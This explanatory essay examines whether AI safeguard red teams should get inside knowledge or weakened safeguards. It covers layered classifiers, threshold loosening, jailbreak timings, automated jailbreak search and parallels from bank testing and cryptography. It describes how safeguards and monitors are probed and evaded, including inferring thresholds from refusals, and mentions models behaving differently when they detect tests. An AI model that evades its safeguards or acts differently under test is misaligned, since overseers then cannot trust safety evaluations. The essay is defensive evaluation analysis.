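# Giving AI red teams more knowledge and weaker safeguards than real attackers face

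## What a safeguard test is and what advantages testers can be given

Companies that offer AI systems to the public add safeguards, which are measures that keep users from getting harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon. To test the safeguards, a company has a red team of people or programs try to defeat them first. The red team stands in for attackers, the people or groups who would misuse the system. It spends much of its time looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

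Red teams work with a limited budget and a deadline, while an attacker may have neither or may be more motivated. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving testers extra advantages to compensate. They start from an argument they call naive, that if the company's own testers can't get simulated harm out of the system, an outsider won't get real harm out of it either. This may not hold if the outsider tries much harder. As examples of advantages, they suggest that testers could have full knowledge of the safeguards, or that the company could loosen the safeguards' settings to make the system easier to attack. They don't estimate how much of either would make up for a given difference in effort.

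### How a safeguarded system handles one request

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe an imaginary developer with the kind of safeguards they expect leading AI companies to use. If a user asks that developer's assistant for help making a pathogen, the request first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones. If the classifier flags the request, the system rejects it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request reaches the assistant, which has been through refusal training. The developer typically trains the model on examples of good refusals, or on pairs of answers with the harmless one labeled, until it declines such requests. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together, and it can also block the answer and log the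 incident.

If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then issues a warning, then bans the user. In the worst cases, a person reviews the incidents and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to come back under another name. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on whatever has been found.

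An attacker needs a single request that gets past the input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier, and needs to find it before the developer bans the account over logged failures. Developers use several layers because no single layer is reliable. Shah and colleagues think it might be impossible to train a model to resist all jailbreaks, and they want developers to run several detection methods together because different methods tend to fail on different inputs.

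Developers who loosen safeguards for a test mostly do so in the classifiers. A classifier's output is often a number. Suppose, using invented figures, that it runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning more likely harmful, and that the developer blocks anything at or above a threshold of 0.5. A student's question about how vaccines work scores 0.1 and goes through, while a disguised request for help with a pathogen scores 0.7 and is blocked. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8 for a test, the pathogen request still scores 0.7 but now goes through. Raising the number therefore loosens the threshold, which can be confusing. The classifier hasn't changed, but it blocks less than it does in the deployed configuration, meaning the model and safeguards exactly as users will meet them.

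The request that scored 0.7 got past the loosened threshold, but the deployed system would have stopped it, so it is only a near miss. A little rewording might or might not bring its score under 0.5. Loosening the threshold never makes the tester's job harder, because any request that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.8.

A very strict threshold would block some harmless requests, because they get scores too. At a threshold of 0.05, the system would refuse the vaccine question. The deployed threshold is a compromise between catching misuse and annoying everyone else. It can also change after launch, when, as Shah and colleagues note, developers can easily make some detectors more or less strict.

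### Testing the model and testing the safeguards

"Red teaming" can refer to two different jobs. One is to find out what a model can do without safeguards. Testers use a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer every request, and measure whether it could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack. The other is to find out how hard it is to get that help when the safeguards are on.

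According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests show whether a system needs safeguards, and red teaming shows whether those safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when describing its external testing. It treats outside experts' probing of a helpful-only model as input on the model's capabilities, and reserves the term "red teaming" for attempts to stress-test particular safeguards.

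The argument over tester advantages is about the safeguard test. For capability tests, Shah and colleagues themselves doubt that outdoing an attacker's effort is worth it. The two tests overlap, though, because the safeguard test that Clymer and colleagues design uses a helpful-only model as a benchmark. Each answer a tester extracts gets a grade from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. The results form a curve for each tester, plotting harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards. But if a developer switches off every safeguard for the testers, the safeguard test becomes a capability test, and nothing the testers find will show how well the safeguards work.

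### Which attacker the test is about

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, set out a procedure for these evaluations in February 2025, and Clymer and colleagues build on it. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers in question and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep that person from getting access at all, and some keep the rest effective over time.
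3. Gather evidence that they suffice. This can be red teaming of the whole set or of single components, runs on fixed datasets, or automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or check it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

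A tester advantage is anything a tester has that the attacker in question would lack, so what counts as an advantage depends on the attacker. In Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. The testers are contractors whom the developer hires for their technical record at evading safeguards, and who earn a bonus for doing it well. This already gives them a considerable advantage over a lone novice, even if the developer shows them no documents. They might have no advantage over a well-funded criminal group.

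### What testers can get

Some advantages consist of information. Roughly from weakest to strongest, a developer can give testers:

- Written descriptions of the safeguards, such as which layers exist and what each one checks. This may not be an advantage at all. Clymer and colleagues point out that if a developer plans to publish such a description at launch, testers who don't have it are worse off than attackers.
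- The policy text, meaning the internal rules on what counts as harmful. It tells a tester where the line runs between what the developer permits and what it forbids.
- Block or pass verdicts from each layer. An ordinary user who gets a refusal may not know whether the model declined or a classifier stepped in. A tester with verdicts knows which layer to work on.
- Classifier scores. If an attempt drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the tester is getting closer, while a bare verdict would have been "blocked" both times.
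- The monitor's reasoning. Some monitors are language models that write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before reaching a verdict. A tester who can read it may learn why an attempt failed.
- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With a copy of the weights a tester can try things without limit, and nothing gets logged. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of red-teaming practice, found that exercises in which language models attack themselves usually require full access of this kind. The record from image recognition suggests how strong it is: after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, Shah and colleagues report, someone with full access to an image classifier can still easily find inputs that fool it.

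A tester with any of the first five is an informed tester, one who knows how the safeguards work or can see their internal output. The order is only approximate. For example, if a safeguard's weakness is a badly drawn rule, the policy text could help a tester more than a month of scores.

The remaining advantages change the conditions of the test. Loosening a threshold is the mildest change to the safeguards themselves, since every layer still runs. Switching a layer off goes further. With the input classifier off, for example, testers can spend all their time on the output classifier.

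Exempting testers from bans leaves the classifiers unchanged but removes the penalty for getting caught, which matters a lot when finding a jailbreak takes hundreds of failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues grant this exemption in their main test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results noisy. To correct for the exemption, the developer tells testers whenever they would have lost their account and adds to their recorded time the delay that a ban would cause an attacker. A separate team estimates that delay by measuring how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't try.

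Testers can also be given more time and money, which is the most direct answer to the worry about effort and the most expensive. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for months after launch, with a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. But they set that budget at what a novice could spend, so it only brings testers level with a novice attacker.

Test designs can also include smaller advantages. Clymer and colleagues let testers pick the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Their testers also see a correctness score after each submission. In one variant, they know the right answer from the start and only have to get the system to produce it. These advantages make the estimate conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk.

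Developers already give testers many of these advantages. At the start of 2024, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, testers most commonly sent requests through the developer's programming interface, and experts sometimes got versions of a model without guardrails. By 2025, testers had much deeper access in at least one case. When UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the safety monitors, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off certain safeguards so that testers could probe parts of the system separately, and it disabled account bans. The company says that real attackers would not have the non-public information or the freedom from bans,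 and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

That arrangement combined so many advantages that outsiders couldn't tell which of them produced the results. This makes it hard to turn the DeepMind proposal into a rule.

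### DeepMind's four-step test

Shah and colleagues make the proposal at the end of a red-teaming procedure that explains some of its appeal. The procedure starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The testers then pick out the assumptions that the argument depends on, such as the assumption that the classifiers detect a user seeking information about a certain stage of making a biological weapon. Next, they look for cases where the assumption fails. If they find any, the developer works out whether the argument still holds without that assumption or whether the safeguards need repair.

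Testers have to know what the developer is assuming, so they begin with some inside knowledge, unlike people who are simply given a product and asked to break it. Attacking one assumption at a time also makes it seem natural to weaken the other safeguards. To test whether the output classifier catches a dangerous answer, testers first need a dangerous answer, and switching off the refusals is a quicker way to get one than jailbreaking the assistant each time. They may then find a hole in one layer that the others would have covered, which is why the fourth step exists. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. An informed tester who learned everything from the builders could pick up their blind spots too.

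Evaluators who accept all of this can still disagree about how much to give the testers. Some would give them advantages to compensate for attackers' greater effort, as DeepMind proposes. Others would tell testers how the safeguards work because they think a defence should hold even when attackers know it. A third group thinks testers should match realistic attackers, because a test against an unrealistically strong attacker measures the wrong risk. Still others would withhold the details and keep every safeguard on, because they worry about leaks and about what a test of a partly dismantled system can show. Which position is right depends on how much knowledge of the safeguards helps a tester, whether results from weakened safeguards carry over to the deployed system, and what a developer can conclude from each kind of result.

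## The case for compensating testers for attackers' greater effort

Six people testing a system full time for a month put in about 1,000 hours in total. After launch, anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks for as long as the system stays online. Most of these people have no interest in weapons, but some who break safeguards for fun or attention post what they find, and somebody with worse intentions can then copy it.

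Shah and colleagues want to compensate for the effort of a single bad actor, but their argument is stronger if it covers all attackers together. If 10,000 people attack a system and only one finds a jailbreak, the others may have it too by the following week. A developer should therefore compare its red team's results with the best result anyone in the whole population gets, rather than with those of a typical attacker or even a very determined one.

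Companies won't hire 10,000 testers, but they can try to help each tester get more done per hour. For example, a tester who can see classifier scores might do in an afternoon what takes an outsider a week. If so, a small team with inside information could do the work of a large group of outsiders.

### What a clean test rules out

An example with invented figures shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a red team works for 1,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. Assume that discoveries come at random at a constant average rate, and that an attacker's hour is as productive as a tester's. If the rate is r per hour, the probability of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r). At a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, this is e^(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 per 1,000 hours, but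 can't conclude that it is zero.

Suppose attackers spend 100,000 hours in total, for example 10,000 people at 10 hours each. At 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours, they would make 300. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, but the clean test does not rule it out. To lower the bound to one discovery by testing alone, the team would need 300,000 hours without a discovery, which is about 150 people working full time for a year.

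Giving testers advantages is meant to achieve the same result with fewer hours of testing. The effort multiplier is how many hours of attacker work equal one hour of work by a tester with these advantages. With a multiplier of 10, the team's 1,000 hours count as 10,000 attacker hours, and the upper bound falls from 300 discoveries to 30. With a multiplier of 300, it falls to one.

Even if attackers make only one discovery on average, the chance that they make at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, and one may be enough if they share it. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a multiplier of about 6,000.

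| Effort multiplier | Upper bound on attackers' discoveries in 100,000 hours | Chance of at least one discovery at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 30 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 1 | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

The multiplier matters most when testers find no jailbreak. If they find one, the developer already knows that the safeguards can fail, and once the developer fixes the flaw, the count of hours without a jailbreak more or less starts again.

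### How much effort jailbreaks take

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which summarises two years of testing. With these jailbreaks, it got forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

The report's headline figure compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to comply with biological misuse requests at a high rate. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

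These numbers measure different tasks, though. On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. The ten minutes exclude the time the original discoverer spent, so they mostly show how long an attack takes once somebody has shared it. This supports the argument about populations, because the discoverer may have needed days while everyone afterwards needed ten minutes.

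One discovery in seven hours is roughly 140 per 1,000 hours, nearly 50 times the upper bound in the example above. A single success is a poor basis for a rate, but no plausible correction would turn this into a clean result. The UK AI Security Institute does expect a novice to need far longer than seven hours. Developers have also given the institute inside information for some of its tests, so its testers may get much more done in seven hours than an outsider would. It also warns that getting a model to comply may be weak evidence of risk, since the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

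The time also depends a lot on what the testers ask for and whose system they attack. Xander Davies, who works at the institute, said in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needs about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about five hours for others, depending on the provider. For requests that companies haven't worked hard to block, the time can drop to about ten minutes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes such differences mainly to how much work each company has done on its defences. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. The institute found almost no correlation (an R² of 0.097) between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attacks in a public competition.

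A developer therefore can't borrow somebody else's seven hours. It can't even borrow its own figure for biology and apply it to cyberattacks.

In 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version held up. Six hours is close to the seven from the earlier test, but that test was about biology, which companies tend to defend more heavily, so the similar times don't show that progress stopped.

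Money is another measure of effort, and it covers computing as well as people's time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a factor of 100, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the low end. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

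The compensation argument applies to results like that last one. The testers found nothing within their budget, but attackers with a larger budget might. Even the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' imaginary safety case has up to $30,000, about twice the testers' budget.

Some evidence also suggests that other testers could do better against the same family of models. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. The institute may also have had better testers or more access. It expected further red teaming to find similar attacks, so it evidently didn't think the repairs had ruled them all out.

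### Whether automation closes the gap

One objection is that developers no longer need people for most of this work. In automated red teaming, a program generates attempts, checks the results and tries again, day and night, on as many copies of the system as the developer can afford. According to the trade news site Forkast, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated jailbreak discovery for GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to running one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, for about 80 years.

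It's unclear how much human work an hour of computing replaces. If it replaced even half an hour of an attacker's work, OpenAI's search would count as 350,000 attacker hours, more than the 300,000 in the invented example. Yet human experts found universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI may have done part of its automated search after those tests, and much of the computing presumably went into finding attacks that it then fixed, so the search wasn't equivalent to 350,000 hours of finding nothing. Even so, the contrast suggests that a huge search of one kind can miss what a few people find quickly by searching differently.

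Attackers can also automate their search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a public institute can build this, a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government probably can too, though perhaps later.

For a system that runs on the developer's own servers, automation still seems to help the developer more than attackers. An automated attack typically makes many failed attempts, and each one gives the developer a chance to log it and ban the account. The developer's automated testing doesn't risk a ban, can start before launch, and can use classifier scores that outsiders never see. The developer can also fix the flaws it finds before anyone else can try to exploit them.

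This advantage shrinks after launch, when attackers can use tools that didn't exist during the test. Developers can respond by continuing to search for weaknesses, as OpenAI has committed to do. The advantage mostly disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can ban an attacker who runs the model at home, and the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

More hours of any kind also won't help much if the model acts differently during a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. They are mainly concerned about undetected dangerous capabilities. But safeguards would also look stronger than they are if a model refused more often in what looked like a test, and a larger automated search could just collect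 more of those refusals.

### How European banks help their testers

Banks had the same problem with time-limited tests, and European regulators have a procedure for it. The European Central Bank published a testing framework called TIBER-EU in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Under it, hired testers attack a financial institution's live systems, imitating criminals or hostile states that might really target it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets binding rules for such tests, which the largest banks must undergo unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified in their case.

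The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives nearly the same reason for helping testers as DeepMind does. Real attackers may have months to prepare and aren't bound by law or ethics, while testers have limited time and money and can't, for example, threaten an employee. Active testing must last at least 12 weeks, which is much longer than a seven-hour jailbreak, but a bank is a large target to test in that time.

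Before the attack, a bank can give testers information about its people, processes and systems. The bank decides how much to give, though the ECB says that banks have learned more from tests where they gave more. During the attack, the bank can give stuck testers a "leg-up" to the next stage, such as information about a target or access to an internal network.

A small group inside the bank, the control team, runs the test and provides the leg-ups. The bank's defenders don't know a test is under way. A test manager from the public authority follows the test throughout. The test manager and the control team must both approve the test plan, including its leg-ups, and any further leg-ups the testers need later.

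Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers must state in their plan what each leg-up consists of, who grants it, by what deadline and through what procedure. Testers can get a leg-up if they have run out of time, if they lack knowledge of the business, or if the bank has kept them out. The European Commission adds the condition that they have no other reasonable way to continue.

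Suppose the plan gives testers four weeks to get into a bank's internal network, and they fail. The control team then gives them an ordinary employee's login, and two weeks later they reach the payment system. The bank has learned that its outer defences held for four weeks against these testers, and that somebody who gets past those defences could reach the payment system. If the testers had started with the login, the bank would have learned only the second fact.

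AI developers could copy this order of events fairly easily, which would avoid the mixture of advantages in OpenAI's arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute. Testers would first work from an ordinary account, then receive one advantage at a time on agreed dates, so the developer could see what they achieved with each. This would take longer, and later results wouldn't be independent because testers would carry over what they learned in earlier stages. But the developer would at least have an unaided result for comparison.

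Banks' records of leg-ups have a gap that AI developers would do well to avoid. The testers' report must list any leg-ups the control team granted, and the summary for the authority must list those the testers used. At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test took place. The European Commission requires the attestation to give the dates of the test, the functions it covered and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, but it doesn't have to mention leg-ups. Someone who sees only the attestation may not know how much help the testers had.

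For banks, this omission does limited damage, because the ECB uses tests to find a bank's weaknesses, not to pass or fail it. Partly to protect that purpose, the European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same bank during the test. A bank that gives testers generous help gets a longer list of things to repair, but it isn't shut down as a result. An AI company often uses its safeguard test to decide whether to release a product, so giving testers generous help could prevent a launch.

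The ECB also limits what banks should hand over in advance. A bank should give the firm researching the attack scenarios only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or ethical limits. Some of the advantages that AI developers give testers would meet this standard, since policy text can leak and a patient attacker could work out which layers of safeguards a system has. But more time wouldn't get an attacker a looser threshold unless they broke into the company and changed it. The bank precedent therefore supports giving testers knowledge and access more clearly than it supports weakening the safeguards.

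Extra knowledge or weaker safeguards can get testers past an obstacle, but this doesn't show how many months of a real attacker's work the help replaces, and nobody has to estimate it.

### Crowds and the size of the multiplier

The multiplier adjusts for a crowd's extra hours but not for its wider range of skills. Suppose only one person in 5,000 has the odd combination of skills needed to notice a certain weakness. A crowd of 10,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one such person, while a red team of six would have about a 0.1% chance. Giving the team 300 times as many hours doesn't help if its members would never think of the idea.

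Inside knowledge can help in such a case, but only if it points toward the weakness. Detailed rules might lead a tester straight to a gap in them. Testers can see from a classifier score how well their attempts worked, but they learn very little from it about attacks they haven't thought of.

Bounties are a more direct way to get variety, because the developer pays for results from people it would never have hired. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards on five biology questions. Testing ran for three months, much longer than other tests with published durations. But applicants needed experience in security, biosecurity or AI red teaming, and the bounty covered only one of the products that offered the model. OpenAI got a larger and more varied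 team, but it was still a small sample of the people who would use the system.

Total hours also overstate how much a crowd of attackers can find. Many attackers try the same public tricks, and 1,000 people who each spend an hour on the same failed idea have searched little more than one person would. Most of them are also less skilled than professional testers. If an expert's hour is worth ten of theirs, the multiplier is 10 even without inside information, and the 300 discoveries in the example become 30. Account bans reduce the number further. The 100,000 hours could therefore be a large exaggeration, and a developer might need much less compensation than in the example.

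However, nobody can say how much less. The same clean test could lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the multiplier is 10 or 6,000, and readers can't tell which applies from the word "compensated". Shah and colleagues themselves say that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

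Even if this argument is right, giving testers advantages is still worthwhile. Testers who find more weaknesses give the developer more to repair, and a failed search by skilled testers is better evidence if they had inside information. But the developer can't claim that the advantages made up for the attackers' greater effort. To support that claim, it would need to run informed and uninformed testers against the same safeguards and compare how long they took. If nobody gets through, there are no times to compare, so the developer would have to measure how many times faster informed testers are against weaker safeguards and hope that the ratio stays the same for stronger ones.

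## The case for assuming that attackers know the defence

Shah and colleagues want to inform testers to save them time, but the developer then has to guess how much time the information saved. Security engineers have an older reason for giving testers the same information. A defence that works only while its design is secret will fail when the design becomes known, so testers should attack it as if that had already happened. This argument doesn't need an effort multiplier, because the informed tester represents an attacker who has the same information.

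A developer can test a defence as if attackers knew its whole design and still keep the design private. The secrecy is then extra protection that the test result doesn't depend on.

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon on secret designs

A cipher is a method for scrambling messages, and its key is the word or number that determines how it scrambles a particular message. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines. He expected correspondents to hide the key, and he required that they be able to memorise it and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie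 Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that the key be changeable.

Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army has to give its codebook to many people, and he says that even if none of them is corrupt, any battle that one of them fights in could expose the system. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. An army that loses its codebook has to write a new one and get it to every officer, but it can replace a lost key by agreeing on a new word.

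Kerckhoffs didn't apply this rule to everyone. For a brief exchange of letters between a few people, he thought many ingenious schemes would do.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the principle into a mathematical assumption in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He assumed that the enemy knows every way the system could scramble a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He expected readers to call this unrealistic, but argued that it is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because anyone who uses a system must expect the enemy to eventually learn how it works.

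He also thought the assumption was weaker than it looks, because an enemy can treat uncertainty about the system as part of the key. Suppose a codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced a message. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If the other two types had equally many, hiding the type would triple the number of possibilities. Adding a single letter to the alphabet would multiply it by 27. A secret design therefore works like a very small key that is very hard to change. (Having many keys isn't enough either. Kerckhoffs could solve substitution ciphers by hand, because some letters are much more common than others.)

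### How cryptographers came to assume even stronger attackers

Cryptographers later assumed that attackers had powers that seemed much stranger than knowing the design. In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message to Bob using a key he has published, but only Bob has the private key that unscrambles it. In *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, Shoup (1998) writes that engineers like to think of such a message as a secure envelope that only Bob can open.

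In the chosen-ciphertext model, an attacker who wants to read one encrypted message can have any other encrypted message decrypted. The formal definition is a game in which the attacker picks two messages, such as "buy" and "sell", and the defender flips a coin to decide which one to encrypt and hand over. The attacker can then have any other encrypted message decrypted, and must guess which of the two was chosen. The encryption is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly significantly more than 50% of the time.

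These attacks rely on Bob unscrambling messages for an enemy. According to Shoup, some people didn't take them seriously because they seemed too hard to carry out and impractical to prevent. The provably secure scheme that Dolev, Dwork and Naor presented in 1991 was indeed impractical, as Shoup estimates that it would have turned one short message into gigabytes of data.

Then, in 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, found that part of this power already existed. His paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* examined SSL, the protocol that protected much of the traffic on the web. A server using SSL would decrypt an incoming message, check its format, and return an error if the format was wrong. The server never revealed the message's contents, but an attacker who sent enough altered messages could combine these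 yes-or-no answers to recover the original.

Bleichenbacher's attack took between 300,000 and 2 million messages in his experiments, which he ran against his own imitation of a server. However, another researcher, Hal Finney, checked three SSL servers and found that two revealed the information the attack needed.

Attackers needed only one bit of information from the server about each message, not the full decryption that the model allows. Designers who had prepared for the model's stronger attacker would have been safe from this one without foreseeing it. Cryptographers had published a better way to format messages four years earlier, and Shoup thinks the standard probably should have adopted it long before the attack. He also describes a new, provably secure scheme that takes only about twice as much computation as the simpler one it builds on.

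An AI system also reveals about one bit each time it refuses or answers a request, but a developer can ban an account long before its 300,000th suspicious request. And one famous case doesn't show that most attacker powers that look unrealistic turn out to be real, because people don't write papers about the ones that never appeared. Cryptographers could assume very strong attackers because they had practical schemes that could withstand them, but AI developers don't yet have safeguards like that.

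### The same rule in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers relearned Kerckhoffs's lesson with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. A typical one is a photo that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to see. Researchers published many defences and reported that they worked against existing attacks. Most of these defences later failed against adaptive attacks, which other researchers designed for each particular defence.

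In early work, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later tested nine defences accepted at a single conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The developers of all nine had claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six completely and one partially, using only the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist.

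Those seven defences had the same flaw. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to an image will push the model towards a mistake. The defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so standard attacks failed, but adversarial examples still existed. Once Athalye and colleagues understood what was hiding the gradient, they could work around it. The two remaining defences trained the model on adversarial examples. They did better, but under attack the models still got only 47% and 15% of images right.

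In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out rules for evaluating defences, including that the evaluator should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. They see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had once included such a test solely to show that some defences failed even then, and they regret not making that purpose explicit. Existing attacks were built against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them merely because it is new. A defence that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive an uninformed one, but the reverse does not follow.

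They do allow other tests. They say that someone protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who can't access the model will evaluate it very differently from someone measuring the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system.

Even informed testing often went wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers have to tune each attack carefully to the defence. A developer can therefore give its red team every document it has and still get a false sense of security if the team doesn't use them well.

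Of these 32 defences, 30 failed at least partly. The sample isn't random, since researchers may pick defences they expect to break, though Athalye and colleagues reduced that problem by covering every defence at the conference that met their criteria. Even so, inventors have a very poor record of evaluating their own defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

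It's less clear how this applies to a chatbot's safeguards. Athalye and colleagues had the weights of the models they attacked, which outsiders usually don't have for a commercial system. Their result shows what attackers can do with both the weights and knowledge of the defence, but not how far they would have got with only a description of the defence. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested adaptive attacks on language models' safeguards, which is closer to the question a developer faces.

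The argument has also spread to audits, in which outsiders examine a company's AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, argues that attacks work better and faster when auditors can see inside the model than when they have black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and look at outputs. Auditors who can see inside the model can also use tools that help diagnose why it behaves as it does, and they can train it further to reveal knowledge it doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues also see advantages in giving auditors information from outside the model.

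Only some of this applies to a safeguard test. Further training can show what a model knows, but that concerns its capability rather than its safeguards. The claim about more effective attacks does apply, and is much the same as the one about image defences.

Tests with outside-only access show how the system behaves in practice, which is partly why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends such access as the minimum for any audit. That recommendation is compatible with the view that outside-only access is not enough. A developer could ask informed testers to look for weaknesses and then check from an ordinary account which weaknesses an outsider could exploit.

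### What could serve as the key

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, but a classifier has no obvious key. Its weights are fixed numbers, and anyone with a copy can predict how it will judge any input. Shannon noted that a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader. A tester who has the weights is in a similar position to that enemy. A developer who shares the weights with a tester gives away more than Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy would have, and so can't cite his principle to justify sharing them.

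The analogy also fails in the classifier's favour. A classifier that made no mistakes would stop even an attacker who had a complete copy of it, whereas no cipher can keep a message from somebody who has the key. Full knowledge only helps attackers find mistakes that exist, though every classifier so far seems to have many.

Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by sending inputs to the system and looking at the results. Several parts of an AI safeguard might meet both conditions.

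The weights are the most obvious candidate for a secret, since a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep them private. But replacing them means training a new model, which is much harder than changing a password. Attackers also may not need an exact copy. Carlini and colleagues describe defences for image models that hid the model's gradients, which attackers recovered using only the model's answers.

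A developer can easily replace a threshold by changing one number, but there aren't many numbers to choose from. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has about 100 possible values, so an attacker could in principle identify it from seven yes-or-no answers. The developer also can't move it very far without blocking harmless requests or letting harmful ones through. However, knowing the threshold doesn't help an attacker much without also knowing how requests score.

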